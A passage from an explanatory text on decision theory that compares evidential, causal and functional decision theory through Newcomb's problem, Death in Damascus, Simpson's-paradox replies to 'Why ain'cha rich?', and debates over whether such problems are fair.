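The last bracket is positive when 2*a* − 1 is greater than 0.001, or equivalently when *a* is greater than 0.5005. Raising *p* then raises the average, so *p* = 1 is best. When *a* is below 0.5005, *p* = 0 is best, and when *a* is exactly 0.5005, every policy has the same value. The threshold is the same for players who don't randomise.

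| Your policy | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Policy-reading predictor, *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| One-box with probability 0.99 | $10 | $990,010 | $892,010 |
| Toss a fair coin | $500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

Randomising doesn't help the agent under any of these rules, though it does against Neal's predictor, which takes a majority vote among several simulations. But someone who one-boxes 99% of the time does far worse under Nozick's rule than under the other two. Nozick's rule is also harder for the predictor to apply, because it has to distinguish certainty from near-certainty. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that even a predictor with access to a program's code may be unable to extract its exact probabilities. It could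 still estimate them by running the program many times, and the payoffs would then change gradually with the policy.

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent chose the best policy at every accuracy they tested. They gave it the payoffs and the predictor's rule, so it had nothing to learn, and the sum above shows why it one-boxed. A causal decision theorist can use this sum as a guide only until the predictor has read her policy.

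Bell and colleagues show that a program learning from experience can end up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as causalists recommend. They studied programs that estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose whichever act seems best. They prove that if such a program keeps trying every act and its policy settles down, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every act it selects is a best act given that the program has that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing under any fixed policy, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. The program can therefore settle only on two-boxing, which yields 5, although always one-boxing would yield 10.

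### Death in Damascus

In some problems you have good reason to want the forecast to be wrong. In "Death in Damascus", which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory, Death is coming for you tomorrow and has already chosen a city based on a forecast of where you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you and Death are in the same city.

CDT gives unstable advice here. Whether you expect to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, you should think that Death is probably in the city you expect to choose, and so you should choose the other. Under EDT, the cities are equally bad if Death is equally good at forecasting either choice.

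Bell and colleagues let Death forecast your policy instead of your act. If you flee with probability *p*, Death goes to Aleppo with probability *p*, and your chance of survival is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is zero if you are certain to stay or certain to flee, and it reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learning program that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can never settle on that policy.

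In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed asks whether you should pay for a coin that Death can't predict. Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about people who choose a city for themselves, you value your life at $1,000,000, and using the coin costs $1,000. The table gives the expected payoffs if you currently think Death is equally likely to be in either city.

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $10,000 | $500,000 |
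| Flee to Aleppo | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay for the coin | $499,000 | $499,000 |

EDT strongly favours paying, and so would FDT, since Death's forecast depends on how you choose a city but can't depend on how the coin lands. CDT recommends against paying whatever you believe about where Death is, because it gives at least one city a survival chance of one half or more, and going there is free. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, since it is obviously better to hide from someone who can't predict where you will hide than from someone who can.

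A causalist can answer that Death has already chosen a city and the coin won't move him. If you think he is equally likely to be in either city, picking one yourself gives you the same chance of survival as letting the coin pick. But the causalist knows that 99% of people who pick for themselves die, and only half of those who use the coin do. This is harder to dismiss than the winnings of one-boxers, because whichever city you pick, the coin would have been better if Death is there. A two-boxer could therefore pay for the coin without giving up dominance reasoning, but standard CDT wouldn't tell him to.

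## What other players' winnings show

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, and two-boxers usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers therefore like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Following the version of their argument in Weatherson (2024), *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, it runs roughly like this:

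1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can foresee this.
3. So CDT recommends an act that foreseeably does worse on average.
4. If you care only about money, it is irrational to choose an act that foreseeably does worse on average.

Therefore, CDT is mistaken.

### Whose average?

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that the argument is circular if "on average" means the expected payoff given the act, because step 4 is then just EDT. The argument could persuade a causalist only if it is about the money players actually take home. Wells thinks it then works best as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's advice is better.

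Read this way, step 1 is a claim about the predictor's accuracy with a population of players. It is true if the share of one-boxers it got right and the share of two-boxers it got right add up to more than 1.001. EDT itself needs only your own credences about the forecast of your choice, and the two can come apart in either direction:

- The predictor was right about 90% of the other one-boxers and 90% of the other two-boxers, but its scanner broke before it examined you. You know that it tossed a coin to decide whether to fill your box. The other one-boxers are far richer than the other two-boxers, but your choice is no evidence about your own box, so EDT recommends taking both.
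- The predictor tossed a coin for everyone else and examined only you, using a method that you have good reason to think is 90% accurate. The other two-boxers average $501,000, which is $1,000 more than the other one-boxers, but EDT recommends one-boxing.

If you are the only person who will ever play, EDT still applies to your choice, but there are no winnings to compare. A one-boxer can't solve this by asking you to imagine a thousand players just like you, because their average winnings are just your own expected payoffs in another form, which makes the argument circular again.

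Schmidtz and Wright give the averages a more modest role, as possible evidence about causes, which a causal decision theorist can accept. They would take one box if the averages were all they knew for certain, because they couldn't rule out that players' choices somehow influence what is in the box. If the box became transparent, they would be confident that it was too late for their choice to influence the contents, and they would take both.

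### Comparing players with the same box

Causalists answer the taunt by saying one-boxers had more money in front of them. Suppose 1,000 people play, half of them one-box, and the predictor correctly predicts 90% of each half.

| | Players with a full box | Players with an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 450 get $1,000,000 | 50 get $0 | $900,000 |
| 500 two-boxers | 50 get $1,001,000 | 450 get $1,000 | $101,000 |

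Two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers, both among players with full boxes and among players with empty ones. One-boxers are ahead overall only because most of them had full boxes. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better overall while the other does better in every subgroup.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million was not there when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's 1978 moral that if a good predictor richly rewards irrational choices he foresees, irrational people will get rich.

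Wells illustrates the reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and other people tend to take both. The one-boxers get rich, but leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't help them. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have. That property makes them rich, just as blue eyes make players rich in Bluecomb.

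Players in Bluecomb who know their own eye colour learn nothing more about the box from their choice, so EDT recommends that they take both boxes. The case is therefore not a counterexample to EDT, but it shows that people can get rich while choosing badly, so the winnings alone don't support one-boxing.

Lewis doubted that his own reply should move a one-boxer. He asked whether everyone could at least agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million only if he foresees the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Let D again be the probability that the box is full given that you one-box, minus the probability that it is full given that you two-box. There are three possibilities:

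- If D is below 0.001, EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. The predictor then fills the box for one-boxers, so D must be close to 1.
- If D is above 0.001, EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. The predictor then fills the box for two-boxers, so D must be close to −1.
- If D is exactly 0.001, EDT counts neither choice as irrational. The predictor then never leaves a million, so D must be about 0.

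No predictor can foreseeably reward choices that EDT counts as irrational, because EDT counts a choice as rational once you expect it to come with a million dollars. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that anyone could foreseeably get rich by being irrational, and two-boxers can consistently affirm it. Lewis called this a "standoff", and Bales (2018) also argues, in *Richness and rationality*, that the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" doesn't settle the debate.

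In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of Frankfurt cases can't defend two-boxing by saying that two-boxers had no opportunity to win more. In one such case, a man votes for a candidate of his own accord, but a device in his brain would have made him do so if he had been about to vote for someone else. Philosophers who use these cases usually say that he couldn't have voted otherwise. A causalist could keep the defence of two-boxing by rejecting that description of the voter.

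Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, looks for a measure of success that a causalist can accept. In his dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. Presumably a million already in the box would not count as wealth the player created.

### When everyone has the same box

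EDT recommends one-boxing in Neal's population-wide problem, even though everyone can foresee that two-boxers will finish $1,000 ahead of one-boxers from the same population. One-boxers therefore can't challenge two-boxers from their own population by asking why they aren't rich.

A player would have to look beyond her own town to see one-boxers come out ahead. Across the ten towns, five with 80% one-boxers and five with 20%, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers are ahead in every town. Step 1 of the argument therefore holds for the ten towns combined but not for any single town.

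Individual forecasts make this easy to miss because they put full and empty boxes in the same population, where one-boxers really are richer than their neighbors. An evidential decision theorist can answer that she doesn't know which kind of town she lives in, so she should compare people across all ten towns. A causal decision theorist will reply that one-boxing can't move her to a different town.

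### Arntzenius's baseball bets

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, tried to use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the results tells her whether she will win her bet.

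EDT recommends the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius claims that a causal decision theorist would ignore the announcements, always bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on belief in backward causation to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. To see why the choice of population matters, suppose people make 100 bets on each team, and the Yankees win 90% of the games in both cases.

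| | After hearing "you will win" | After hearing "you will lose" | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bets on the Yankees | 90 bets win $1 | 10 bets lose $2 | Gain of $0.70 |
| 100 bets on the Red Sox | 10 bets win $2 | 90 bets lose $1 | Loss of $0.70 |

Among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do $1 better than those who bet on the Yankees. Before the announcement, EDT favours betting on the Yankees, and people who bet that way do better overall. Wells agrees that Arntzenius's argument seems to work only if you confuse the point of view before the announcement with the one after it.

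This defence of EDT is another case of Simpson's paradox and has the same form as the causalist's defence of two-boxing. Under EDT, you should compare yourself with people who have the same evidence as you, including the same announcement. Under CDT, you should compare yourself with people in the same circumstances, such as the same box contents or the same winning team, even if you don't know those circumstances. Each side can therefore dismiss an unfavourable average by saying that it combines groups that should be considered separately.

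Arntzenius's claim about the causal decision theorist also depends on the assumption that the bettor has no beliefs about which bet he will place. If a bettor expects to back the Yankees and hears that he will lose, he should conclude that the Red Sox will win. Under causal decision theory, he should then switch his bet.

Arntzenius's other example uses transparent boxes. People who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million end up richer than followers of either EDT or CDT. Arntzenius calls these people insane and thinks their wealth is no reason to copy them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares count it in favour of FDT. An evidential decision theorist who taunts two-boxers for being poorer must then explain why she isn't as rich as an FDT agent. She can reply that, among people who see a full box, those who take both do better, but this sounds much like the causalist answer she rejects.

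### A game with equal opportunities

Wells wanted a case in which followers of EDT do worse and can't blame unequal opportunities. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000 in a box. You must take the box and accept what's in it, but you can choose to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, and there seems to be no reason to pay.

After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay the $3,000 and sets a light:

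- If the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that you will take it for free, the light goes on.
- If it contains the bill and the forecast is that you will pay, the light stays off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses a coin to decide.

You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. With a perfect predictor, EDT gives these expected payoffs, leaving out the $2,000:

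| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| You see that the light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| You see that the light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| You haven't looked | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and you pay for the box, it must contain the cheque, because the light would have been off if the box held a bill and the predictor had forecast that you would pay. If you take the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three. Similar reasoning favours paying when the light is off.

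An EDT agent can foresee that she would pay for the box if she looked at the light. She therefore pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever he sees and gains $1,000 on average. The same fair coin determines what is in both their boxes, so Wells concludes that the EDT agent does worse because EDT gives bad advice.

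A defender of EDT could answer that the EDT agent would do just as well if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind himself either and doesn't need to.

*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (Ahmed 2020) argues that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the comparison is unfair because the two agents start with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson points out that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs, since one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers an empty one. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, then the original taunt relies on an unfair comparison too. This seems right, so a defender of EDT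 can reject Wells's argument only if she gives up her own.

In another of Weatherson's cases, the agents have the same beliefs when their theories disagree. You see how a fair coin lands and announce "Up" or "Down". A demon that has already forecast your strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. After heads, everyone should say "Up", which pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if it doesn't. After tails, EDT recommends "Down", which pays 44 if the demon has foreseen it. But this strategy reveals how the coin landed, so an EDT agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, or 42 on average. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" both times. The demon then learns nothing from the announcement and has to guess at random, so the agent gets 127 on average.

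If the prize of 400 were less than 60, followers of EDT would do better on average. That prize is available only after heads, when both theories give the same advice, so it is irrelevant to the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that the average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand. He also concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use them to show which act is rational now, but he leaves open whether theories like FDT can use them this way.

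### Is Newcomb's problem fair?

Some problems plainly reward people for bad reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward people who follow this rule and punish everyone else, but the followers' wealth wouldn't show that the rule was any good. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem rewards bad reasoning in the same way.

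Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds to what you will choose, not how you reach that choice. If it foresees that you will one-box, you get the million, whether your reason is EDT, FDT or a superstition about transparent boxes. They think a problem can fairly reward or punish people for predictions about their acts, but not directly for their decision procedures. They say you need only "predictably take one box" to get the million. A causalist will reply that by the time you decide how many boxes to take, you can no longer affect the prediction.

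They add that dismissing one-boxers' success by calling one-boxing irrational begs the question, since the two sides dispute whether it is rational. The dismissal is more reasonable when we already know that a theory gives bad advice elsewhere, as the alphabetical rule does. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes the related argument that the riches EDT's followers win in Newcomb problems don't vindicate the theory, because their success doesn't generalise.

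A predictor that responds to a named theory is easy to classify by this standard. Suppose it fills the opaque box only for followers of CDT, and every player knows this rule and which theory she follows. Each player can then work out what is in her box, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes. CDT agents get $1,001,000 and the others get $1,000 for the same choice. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two people who make the same choice get the same amount if the predictor foresees both choices correctly.

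The problem in which Omega simulates a TDT agent, no matter who is playing, is harder to classify. Its payoff depends on a prediction of what that agent does, and for most players that agent is someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction covers only predictions about the player's own acts.

By Wells's standard, the problem seems fair. Everyone faces the same full box, and TDT agents leave with $1,000 less than CDT and EDT agents. If a causalist asked the TDT agents why they aren't richer, they would answer that they never had the chance to win $1,001,000, because if their procedure had recommended two-boxing, the simulated agent would have two-boxed too and the box would have been empty. So the two sides can't settle whether the players had equal opportunities until they agree on what would have been different if a TDT agent had two-boxed, which is part of what their theories disagree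 about.

FDT's defenders sometimes need the causalist's answer too. Against the predictor that uses bowling scores, an FDT agent who doesn't know her score takes both boxes. If her score is typical of two-boxers, she will probably leave with $1,000, while one-boxers average $800,000. When they ask why she isn't rich, she has to answer, as Lewis did, that the million was never available to her.
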